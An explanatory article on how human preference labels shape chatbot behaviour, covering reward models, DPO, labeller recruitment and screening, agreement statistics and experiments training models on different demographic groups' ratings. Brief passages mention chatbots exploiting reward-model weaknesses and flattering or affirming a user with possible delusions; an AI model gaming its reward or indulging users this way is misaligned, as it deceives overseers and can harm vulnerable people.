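# How the labelling of training data shapes chatbot behaviour: who labels, how disagreements are settled, and whether rare cases are included

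## How do people's labels become a chatbot's behaviour?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust the parameters until the model is good at predicting the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, they turn this text predictor into an assistant, partly by using human judgement. People called labellers read a conversation, compare two or more possible replies and record which is better. These records are called preference data.

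Somebody has to decide who labels the data, how to handle disagreements between labellers, and which conversations they see. How much those decisions shape the finished chatbot, and whether they explain failings such as overconfidence and flattery, depends on how training uses the labels to adjust the chatbot's parameters.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

Pretraining alone does not make a model helpful. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. Much later work followed the approach they used to train their model, InstructGPT. The team, at OpenAI, hired about 40 contractors to write example replies to customers' prompts and to prompts the contractors wrote themselves. The researchers then trained GPT-3, OpenAI's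 pretrained model at the time, to imitate the replies to about 13,000 such prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

Recognising a good reply is usually easier than writing one, so in the next step the contractors ranked replies generated by models. They ranked between four and nine replies for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four replies yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36.

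An invented comparison will serve as a running example. A user writes that they have stopped their medication and now see everything clearly. Answer A is warm and affirming, while answer B is cautious and urges the user to contact a doctor. Five labellers compare the two, and three prefer A. The user may simply be feeling better, or may be entering a manic or psychotic episode. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, count colluding with delusions and encouraging manic behaviour among the harms a chatbot's reply can do.

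Three choices by the builders decide what this comparison teaches:

- Who the five labellers are. They might be gig workers, psychiatrists, or people who have lived through psychosis themselves.
- What becomes of the 3–2 split. A might simply win, the record might keep the proportion, or a senior clinician might overrule the majority.
- Whether such a message is in the data at all. It is rare in ordinary use, so builders who only sample ordinary traffic may never collect one.

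The instructions given to labellers also affect the labels. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the finished models. The same group of people might well split differently over which answer is better under those two sets of instructions.

### The reward model and what its scores mean

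Labellers cannot judge every answer a chatbot produces during training, so developers train a second model to predict what labellers would choose. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The usual link between the numbers and people's choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

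If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is 73%. A lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Statisticians call this gap the log odds that a labeller prefers A. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predictions, because they depend only on the gap. Ouyang and colleagues could therefore shift their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero, and they did so.

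To fit the scores, developers compute a penalty of −log P for each recorded comparison, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the labeller's choice. They then adjust the model's parameters to reduce the total penalty. If they enter all five judgements from the running example separately, the penalty on this item is smallest when the model gives the majority's choice a probability of 0.60, which means a score gap of log(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. If they record only the majority's verdict, which *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes as standard practice, the penalty keeps shrinking as the gap widens, so this item sets no limit on the gap. In practice, other items limit it, because the same parameters determine the scores for all of them.

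A fitted score therefore predicts how popular an answer would be among the people who supplied the labels. It measures truth or safety only as far as those people noticed and rewarded them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook treatment, warns that pairwise choices may hide the intensity of a preference. The formula also gives each answer one score for everybody, so the same 60% preference for an answer can come from five nearly indifferent people or from two firmly opposed camps.

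The reward model learns to score answers highly when they have features that tend to appear in the answers labellers prefer. If warm, affirming answers win often enough in comparisons about job interviews and holiday plans, the model can also score them highly in reply to a message about stopped medication, even if no labeller ever saw such a message. When rare cases are left out of the data, the chatbot handles them with whatever behaviour carries over from ordinary cases.

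### Training against the scores

Once developers have a reward model, they have the chatbot answer new prompts, use the reward model to score each answer, and adjust the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step is reinforcement learning, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For InstructGPT, the reinforcement learning step used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so the labellers influenced it only through the reward model.

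The algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), did not maximise the bare score. For an answer y to a prompt x it maximised, in essence,

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π is the probability that the chatbot in training gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability under the fine-tuned model it started from, and β sets the price of drifting away from that starting point. The penalty is there because a reward model is only an approximation, and a chatbot that trains hard against it will find answers that score well for bad reasons. Better models have not made this go away. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), engineers at the chipmaker NVIDIA reported that larger and more capable chatbots increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when the reward model is the smaller or weaker of the two.

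β also bears on the 3–2 split. If training reached the exact optimum of this objective, the odds of the chatbot giving A rather than B would be their starting odds multiplied by exp((rA − rB)/β). Say that A and B began equally likely and that the reward model has the split exactly right, with a gap of 0.41. With β at 1, the chatbot gives A 60% of the time, just as the labellers would. With β at 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1 and it gives A 98% of the time. Real training does not reach the optimum, but the direction is clear: a narrow majority among labellers can become something close to a fixed habit, even when the reward model has recorded the division faithfully.

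An InstructGPT model trained this way had 1.3 billion parameters, and labellers preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and themselves.

*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a chatbot on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Training raises the chatbot's probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with the change in the chatbot's own log-probabilities in place of the reward model's scores. The data still depends on who labels it, how disagreements are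 settled, and whether rare cases are included. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, avoided DPO because DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, whereas a reward model can score the chatbot's current answers.

Developers also adjust the rewards used in training. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's engineers added bonuses for shorter answers and shorter reasoning to the reward model's scores, and verbosity fell by 30% during training. Anyone attributing a chatbot's manner to its labellers first has to rule out adjustments like these.

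### Where human labels enter a pipeline in 2026

The InstructGPT method is now one of several. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's account of its latest open model, shows which parts of the job people still do.

People now write few of the demonstrations. The chat examples for fine-tuning Nemotron 3.5 Super include answers by other companies' models, among them Qwen, Kimi and Gemma. Reinforcement learning then uses either a verifier or a reward model to score the answer to each prompt. A verifier checks answers mechanically, so it doesn't need a labeller's preference. For a programming problem, it compiles the code, runs it against tests, and awards 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise. Human experts may still have set the task and decided what counts as success, as in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), where part of the reward is the share of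 required criteria that the model meets.

Open-ended conversation has no such test, so training again uses preference data. NVIDIA's engineers trained a specialised copy of the model, the "alignment teacher", mainly by RLHF on a blend that included newly collected preference data. The reward model was an AI judge, a language model that reasons about two answers before scoring them. It compared each of the teacher's answers with one from another, fixed model, and the reward was the average across the criteria of a rubric. The engineers then trained the main model to match its various teachers token by token, using the alignment teacher for 20% of the prompts in one stage and 30% in the next. Labellers' preferences therefore pass through an AI judge and a teacher before they reach the public chatbot.

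An AI judge still depends on labellers, because it has to learn what people like from somewhere. The RLHF data for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a related NVIDIA model, combined HelpSteer3, a collection of comparisons by paid labellers, with votes by visitors to the public chatbot-comparison site Arena and some synthetic safety data. NVIDIA trained the model's AI judge using the HelpSteer3 method. The Rufus-Air team commissioned no labels and used an open reward model instead. That is cheap and easy to reproduce, but it means that other people had already decided who labelled the data, how disagreements were settled and whether rare cases were included.

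*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), for example, drew on more than 6,400 labellers in 77 countries and regions. Three to five of them independently scored each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept the three closest scores, discarded the pair if these spanned more than two points, and otherwise rounded their average.

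If the three people who prefer A in the running example give scores of −2, −2 and −1, and the two who prefer B each give +2, the three closest scores are those favouring A. They average −1.67, which rounds to −2, meaning "A is better". The procedure discards both dissenting scores, so the reward model trains on an item that looks exactly like one on which nobody disagreed.

Wang and colleagues might have removed the item before this stage, because they had already filtered out conversations with potentially unsafe content, including harmful and illegal material. Such a filter could pass a calm message about medication but might remove one that mentioned suicide.

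### How to read an agreement statistic

Researchers who publish preference data often report how well the labellers agreed. The simplest measure is a percentage. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors, for example, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. But some agreement happens by chance, since two people choosing between two options by tossing coins would agree half the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two labellers agree on 80 of 100 items, and chance alone would produce 50 agreements. Then

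kappa = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

Kappa measures agreement relative to chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. If two labellers agree on 80 items out of 100 when chance would give 50, they have achieved 60% of the possible improvement over chance, a kappa of 0.6. The chance figure depends on the labellers' habits. If each of them picks the longer answer 90% of the time, they would agree on 82 items by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), and the same 80 agreements give a kappa of about −0.11, which is worse than chance.

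When labellers grade on a scale, a weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Krippendorff's alpha does the same for any number of labellers, even when some ratings are missing. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between the labellers. When Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers to mental health prompts, the ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 depending on which quality they were rating, so at the low end less than a tenth of the variation came from differences between the answers.

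An agreement score calculated after researchers have removed disagreements is a poor guide to how much the labellers disagreed. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, after removing outlying scores and contested items. Zhang and colleagues report 0.268 for MultiPref, another preference dataset. They also report 0.389 for HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA collection, after restoring the high-disagreement items that its public release leaves out. Filtering does not explain the whole gap, because the datasets differ in other ways and Wang and colleagues also credit strict recruitment and quality control.

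High agreement also doesn't make a label right. If five labellers all missed the warning signs in the medication message, they would agree perfectly on the wrong label.

### Two senses of calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence and outcome, and in this field the word has two uses that are easy to run together.

If a chatbot is well calibrated about facts, then, for example, about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. A related aim is for the chatbot to decline to answer when it does not know. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes training a model to do this by rewarding it for abstaining when uncertain rather than making something up.

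A reward model is well calibrated if its predictions match how often people prefer one response to another. If 60% of labellers prefer response A to response B, the model should give A a 60% chance of being preferred. Zhang and colleagues say that, ideally, the model's scores for two responses should be far apart when people agree on which is better, and close or equal when people are split.

A system can be good at predicting labellers' choices and still be bad at judging what is true of the user. If three of five labellers preferred answer A, a reward model that puts A at exactly 60% has predicted their split correctly. But none of the five had any way to check whether the user really does see clearly since stopping the medication.

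## Who does the labelling?

Most of the public facts about labellers come from papers that developers published between 2020 and 2022, when groups of labellers were small enough to survey. The workforce now includes thousands of contractors, some hired for specialist knowledge. Much of the recent evidence about them comes from leaked documents, anonymous interviews and a trade union's survey.

### The groups of 2020 to 2022

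Ouyang and colleagues recruited InstructGPT's contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Nineteen of the 40 or so answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. About 22% of respondents (four people) were Filipino, another 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American. Almost nine in ten had a degree, but none had a doctorate, and none were over 64. OpenAI's earlier labellers, who compared summaries for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), were a mixed group that leaned white and American.

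Anthropic, the company behind Claude, instead recruited US residents on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, and freelancers on Upwork (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Each worker typed a message, read two replies and chose the more helpful one. In separate sessions, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. Because these labellers wrote the messages themselves, they knew what they had meant. InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged replies to other people's prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that a labeller's reading of a prompt may differ from what its writer meant.

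Sparrow, another chatbot of 2022, came from Google's laboratory DeepMind. All its labellers lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language, according to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). The developers' own surveys show how little these groups resembled one another:

| Group | Male | Under 35 | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT contractors (19 respondents) | 50% | 74% | 32% |
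| Anthropic's general workers (115 respondents) | 47% | 25% | 82% |
| Anthropic's "select" workers, who got the priority tasks (28 respondents) | 54% | 46% | 68% |
| Sparrow labellers | 45% | 48% | 81% |

These surveys count people, but a reward model learns from labels, and some people supply far more labels than others. A dataset with many participants can therefore mostly reflect the work of a few dozen. When Bai and colleagues chose which workers to keep, around 20 people had produced about 80% of their data. In related Anthropic work, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), 324 US workers tried to provoke models into harmful answers, and about 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks.

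Where developers recruit labellers greatly affects whom they get. Google's *LaMDA* (2022), a paper on an earlier chatbot, acknowledges that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among the crowdworkers and attributes this to how Google recruited them.

Opening the work to volunteers does not necessarily make the labellers more varied. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a public project in which more than 13,500 people wrote and rated messages in 35 languages. In a survey answered by only 270 contributors, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. The organisers advertised the survey on the project's Discord server, so it probably over-represents the most active volunteers. This bias matters less for judging the data, because a small number of very active volunteers contributed a large share of it.

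### How screening makes labellers more alike

Ouyang and colleagues used four criteria to select InstructGPT's contractors. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked answers by quality, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own judgements on both tasks. They also graded applicants' written replies to sensitive prompts from 1 to 7, with a rough cutoff of 6. Finally, applicants named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers asked this because the law prevented them from hiring by demographic group.

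An agreement test removes careless applicants, but it can also remove careful ones who hold different views. Suppose some applicants favour warm answers, while others favour cautious ones, as the researchers do. The two groups disagree on 40% of the test items, and everyone applies their own standard correctly 90% of the time. A cautious applicant then matches the researchers on 90% of items. A warm applicant matches them on 90% of the uncontested items but only 10% of the contested ones, or 58% overall (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). If the groups disagree on only 10% of items, the warm applicant scores 82%. A pass mark between 58% and 82% would therefore exclude the warm applicant from the first test but not the second. How much the test narrows the range of views depends on how many contested items the researchers include.

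The pressure to conform can continue after hiring. Bai and colleagues describe a common system of quality control in which researchers label a small set of items themselves, mix those items into everyone's ordinary work, and compare each labeller's answers with the researchers' "gold labels" and with other labellers' answers. Labellers then have a reason to give the answer they think the researchers want, and newcomers have a reason to copy veterans. If the gold label in the running example is B, a labeller who prefers A has an incentive to choose B. OpenAssistant's points system worked in a similar way, since contributors could gain points when others ranked their replies highly and lose them when others voted the replies down.

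In 2022, Anthropic spot-checked workers' writing instead of using agreement tests. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge answers well. They later found that workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, a rate they call poor compared with similar projects.

The team also tried having workers review one another's conversations. Workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because it is harder to choose between two replies in a sophisticated conversation. A developer who dismissed people for low agreement would therefore lose some of the labellers doing the most demanding work. The team also tried a broader, international group of Mechanical Turk workers, but judged their data considerably worse from spot checks alone, and so kept to US residents with the site's "Masters"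 qualification.

The evidence that screening produces agreement is weaker than the argument suggests. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them, and these labellers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, against 72.6% for the screened contractors. The researchers were not testing the effect of screening, and the groups may have differed in other ways, so the figures don't show that screening lowers agreement. But they are a good reason not to assume that a screened group is uniform.

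### Project Lily and the market for specialists

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology news site 404 Media on 14 September 2026, reports that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the replies. The article is based on leaked documents and an interview with someone who works with the prompts. A contractor chooses a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and criticises a set of replies. One instruction guide describes the desired style as "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human.

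Contractors sometimes also see a summary of the user's earlier requests to ChatGPT. This could help with the medication message if, for example, it showed that the user had recently asked about bipolar disorder. A guide tells contractors to escalate tasks that raise potential safety concerns, so the message might leave the ordinary queue, but only if the contractor recognised the danger.

OpenAI told 404 Media that a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information from conversations before contractors see them. The company acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through.

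Mercor, a firm that hires people to review ChatGPT material, says it chooses its experts for their "expertise and judgement" (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports that pay on some assignments exceeds $50 an hour. For comparison, Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming project paid its Upwork freelancers $20 an hour and its Mechanical Turk workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations.

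Plenty of data work still pays much less. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Communications Workers of America union and the campaign group TechEquity, combines a survey of 160 US data workers with 15 interviews. Median pay was $15 an hour. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. These percentages may not hold for chatbot labellers as a whole, because the study covers data work in general, including rating search results, and its publishers campaign for better conditions.

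In the survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. More than half of those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A labeller in a hurry can still judge whether an answer is polite and well organised, but may have no time to check whether it is true.

Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay workers by the hour, than on Mechanical Turk, where payment per task encouraged quicker conversations. Mechanical Turk workers supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers had told workers to reward only honest answers, but workers often preferred answers with broken web links. Nobody tested whether hourly pay would have changed this.

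### Four ways labellers can be alike

Demographic similarity among labellers is the easiest kind to survey, and developers can reduce it by recruiting more widely. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some dataset builders seek out under-represented groups. This adds variety to the labels only where people's judgements differ between demographic groups.

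Labellers can also share a profession, so using specialists may correct one set of blind spots and introduce another. Five psychiatrists from five countries might all see possible mania in the medication message, where five gig workers might see good news. But they might also share an assumption that people who have lived through psychosis would dispute, such as one about how urgently anyone who stops medication needs a doctor. Using specialists doesn't guarantee agreement either. Consistency among Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists was very low.

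Shared instructions can make even a very mixed group label alike. If thousands of contractors reward warmth because they are following a guide, the chatbot's warmth reflects the guide's author more than the contractors, and replacing the contractors might change little. Developers differ in how much they prescribe. Bai and colleagues gave workers advice and examples but largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Ouyang and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for each task and revised them during the project. Such revisions can leave a dataset in which similar answers have different labels because the rules changed between them.

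Finally, labellers can rely on the same AI tools. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* points out that when a developer openly uses an AI judge, decisions move from the people contributing data to the model and whoever writes its prompt. The same shift happens when labellers secretly ask a chatbot which answer is better, but then the developer doesn't know which labels came from a chatbot, or from which one. Recruiting a more diverse group would not help if its members all consulted the same chatbot.

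### Labellers who use AI or choose at random

Contractors on OpenAI projects may not use AI to do the work. On 22 September 2026 Cox reported that several had lost their jobs for breaking this rule. One contractor said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor replied that its contracts prohibit this and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

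These accounts establish that some workers use chatbots to do their labelling, but they don't give a rate. Even a full count of dismissals would include only the people reviewers caught, and the reviewers' methods are imprecise. According to an internal document, reviewers are not allowed to use AI detectors, which OpenAI's projects treat as unreliable, and must judge the overall pattern of someone's work. Signs include repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and very fast completion. Reviewers could easily suspect a quick worker who likes dashes, and miss one who asks a chatbot to choose and then writes the comments by hand.

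Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies and said they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. The contractor wasn't sure this made much difference, since hundreds of others were also rating results.

They may well be right, but the same reassurance doesn't extend to AI use. Suppose that 52% of conscientious labellers prefer answer A, and that one labeller in ten does something else:

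- If that tenth choose at random, A's share of the votes is 51.8%, and A still wins.
- If they deliberately pick whichever answer they think is worse, A's share is 51.6%, and A still wins.
- If they all ask the same chatbot and it favours B, A's share falls to 46.8%, and B wins.

Random choices weaken the signal, but a shared tool can reverse it, possibly in the same direction on every similar item. The risk is greatest where people are closely divided. If 80% of conscientious labellers preferred A, the same use of AI would still leave A with 72%.

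### What developers disclose

OpenAI has published much less about its labellers since InstructGPT. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values and gather data, reports details of the InstructGPT contractors but finds no further information for GPT-4 and later work. The survey says 53% of the InstructGPT contractors were based in South-East Asia, but in Ouyang and colleagues' table that figure is the share who gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. Disclosure varies between developers. NVIDIA's researchers, for example, gave the number of labellers and countries behind HelpSteer3-Preference.

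Companies have also told users about human review. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviews chats from users who opt in, after removing account identifiers, and that Google's Gemini carries a notice that humans review some saved chats. When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their conversations, the company did not answer, but it pointed to a help page after the article appeared.

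Those statements concern whose chats people read. Tracing a chatbot's manner to its labellers requires knowing who reads those chats, how many people supply most of the labels, how the developer selected these labellers, and what instructions they followed. Bai and colleagues published all of this for Anthropic's models in 2022.

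## Does the choice of labellers change the chatbot?

Who labels a chatbot's training data matters only if different groups judge the same answers differently and those differences affect what the trained chatbot writes. Several studies have found differences between groups' judgements, most of them small. Far fewer have trained models on each group's judgements and compared the results. The most direct test is a single experiment from November 2025.

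### Do groups judge the same answers differently?

A fair comparison needs people from different groups to judge the same answers. PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, contains 27,172 comparisons by 1,500 people, who chose between answers from 21 language models in conversations that were often about values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most diverse open preference dataset before its own. But only one person labelled each prompt, so different groups did not judge the same answers. If older participants preferred more cautious answers than younger ones did, the data could not show whether their tastes differed or the older participants had asked about riskier subjects.

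In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Díaz and colleagues at Google drew on 96 labellers in India and the United States, and had 40 of them read each of 990 conversations with a chatbot. The labellers answered 24 questions about whether the chatbot's last reply was safe, covering harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation. Women's ratings closely resembled one another and differed significantly from men's, which varied more. US labellers agreed with one another more than Indian labellers did.

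The team had run the same exercise four months earlier, and 19 people took part both times. Eleven of them contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Each person could give at most 24,750 answers in a round (990 conversations with 25 questions each, including one about whether the conversation made sense), so that person changed at least 12.9% of theirs. Some of the apparent difference between two groups of a few dozen people may therefore come from individuals who would answer differently if asked again.

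The same six researchers, with others, published the DICES ("diversity in conversational AI evaluation for safety") dataset in 2023. In one part of it, 123 people rated each of 350 conversations. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, report a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.24 for these ratings, which means the raters disagreed a great deal. Their demographics explained little of this disagreement. Xu and colleagues used demographics to predict ratings in five datasets, and the largest coefficient for DICES was 0.56, for race. In the other four datasets, which covered toxicity, offensiveness, politeness and doctors' communication with patients, the largest coefficients ranged from 1.35 to 2.53. This comparison is rough because the datasets use different rating scales, but Xu and colleagues also conclude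 that the demographic signal in DICES is weak. They suggest that harmfulness is complicated to judge.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey, with 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

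Ali and colleagues report that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. The 18% refers to odds, so the difference in ratings is smaller than it sounds. If half of women call an answer toxic, their odds of doing so are 1 to 1. Men's odds are 18% lower, or 0.82 to 1, which means about 45% of men call it toxic. If 30% of women call an answer toxic, about 26% of men do.

Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of calling an answer emotionally aware, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. Men were less likely than women to see stereotypical bias, and people in their fifties were less likely than those under 31 to find an answer helpful. Ratings from participants in Germany and the United States did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

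The regression compared 14 demographic categories with a reference group on each quality, and 7 of these 70 comparisons were statistically significant. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce three or four. Some of the seven are unlikely to be due to chance even with this many comparisons, including the finding that Black participants rated the answers as more sensitive. The evidence is weaker for conservatives' higher ratings for emotional awareness (p = 0.01, meaning that chance would produce a gap this large about once in 100 tries).

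### Training a separate model on each group's ratings

In their first training experiment, Ali and colleagues compared three pairs of groups: women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. They trained a separate model on each group's ratings, using DPO with the higher-rated answer as preferred and the lower-rated one as rejected. Both groups in a pair contributed the same number of ratings so that neither model had more training data. This made some of the training sets small. Only 138 participants were Black and each rated five answers, so the comparison by ethnicity used at most 690 ratings per group.

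The team repeated the training on seven models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored each of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 for toxicity and as either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness. The researchers pooled the differences across the seven models.

| Groups compared | Difference in participants' ratings | Pooled difference between trained models |
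|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative | Conservatives' odds of calling an answer emotionally aware were 27% higher | Liberal-trained models scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness (p = 0.010) |
| White and Black | Black participants' odds of calling an answer emotionally aware were 44% higher | White-trained models scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness (p = 0.001) |
| Female and male | Men's odds of calling an answer toxic were 18% lower | Female-trained models scored 0.035 lower on toxicity (p = 0.002) |

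So if the judge counted 50 of every 100 answers from the conservative-trained model as emotionally aware, it would count about 55 of every 100 from the liberal-trained one.

These differences are small, but some are large relative to the overall effect of training. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, and the gap between female-trained and male-trained models was about a seventh of that. In the same study, the method of handling disagreement mattered more than the labellers' gender. Training on everyone's ratings improved emotional awareness by only 0.083, and the gaps of 0.049 and 0.046 between groups were more than half of that. These fractions are rough because the models trained on everyone's ratings had more data.

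The differences between groups of labellers did not measurably carry over from one quality to the other. Models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness, and models trained on different groups' ratings of emotional awareness did not differ significantly in toxicity. The two qualities were still related, since training on everyone's toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as training on ratings of emotional awareness did.

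The choice of labellers also had no consistent effect on general knowledge. The White-trained version of one model, Qwen3-14B, answered 61.4% of 1,000 test questions correctly, against 58.8% for the Black-trained version. With a smaller model, the Black-trained version did better, by 24.8% to 21.9%.

### Why might the trained models differ?

The differences in ratings shown in the table can't have caused the differences between models in any simple way, because DPO learns only which of two answers is better. If Black participants had just rated every answer half a point higher for emotional awareness than White participants did, both groups would have put the answers in the same order, and the two models would have learned the same thing.

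The models can differ only if the groups ranked some answers differently or one group's ratings were noisier. Noisier ratings would weaken the training and leave a model closer to where it started. Noise seems an unlikely explanation in the gender comparison, because women agreed among themselves about toxicity as much as men did, with an alpha of 0.38 in both groups. For the other comparisons it is hard to tell. Ali and colleagues report alphas of 0.39 for liberals, 0.33 for conservatives, 0.35 for White participants and 0.44 for Black participants, but these also describe toxicity ratings, and the models in those comparisons learned from ratings of emotional awareness.

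The use of GPT-4o-mini as the judge also casts doubt on the results, mainly the comparison by ethnicity. If it judges emotional awareness more as White people do, a model trained on White labellers' ratings will score better even if Black users would prefer one trained on Black labellers' ratings. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) as judges of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. Most matched White labellers' ratings more closely than Black labellers', and all matched those of college-educated labellers most closely. They matched men's and women's ratings about equally well.

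This result is a reason to trust the gender comparison more than the one by ethnicity, although GPT-4o-mini was not one of the 23 and emotional awareness was not one of the tasks. Ali and colleagues checked their judge against two human experts, who agreed with it 85% of the time on 50 answers. That shows the judge was broadly competent, but not whose standards it shared with the experts. A better test would be to have new Black and White participants rate both models' answers.

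The results also may not hold for other prompts or models. Every prompt in the experiment concerned gender, and many were hostile. One asked why the women of a particular country were so aggressive and stupid, and the answer accepted the premise. Ali and colleagues sensibly kept to one subject so that differences in topic would not obscure differences between participants. But this means the experiment can't show whether liberals and conservatives would train different chatbots for coding help or for the medication message.

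The answers came from an "uncensored" model, trained without the usual safety filtering. The seven models the team trained were also uncensored, or had been modified to remove their tendency to refuse, so their toxicity could fall a lot. A commercial chatbot that rarely insults anyone can't become much less toxic, whoever labels its data.

### Demographics predict little about one labeller

The alphas also measure disagreement within each group. All six are between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement, so replacing one woman with another could easily change a label.

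The published regression results allow a rough estimate of how much of the variation in ratings demographics explain. The regression treats each rating as reflecting a hidden score that includes random variation, with a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. Men's hidden toxicity scores were 0.197 lower than women's on average. With equal numbers of men and women, this gap adds a variance of (0.197/2)², or 0.0097, which is about 0.3% of 3.29. Similar calculations, allowing for group sizes, give less than 1% for each of the other significant differences. The true shares are lower, because the total should also include variation between participants and between answers.

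Attempts to predict individual people's labels have had mixed results. Xu and colleagues built a model that combines the text with the labeller's identity and demographics, and sends each case to parts of the model that can specialise in different groups. On more than 107,000 comments rated for toxicity, it predicted individual ratings better than every alternative they tried, for every demographic group. But it also used the identity of any labeller who had appeared in the training data, so the result doesn't show how much demographics contributed. On the DICES safety ratings, a simpler system based on a Llama model did better, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the small role of demographics in that dataset.

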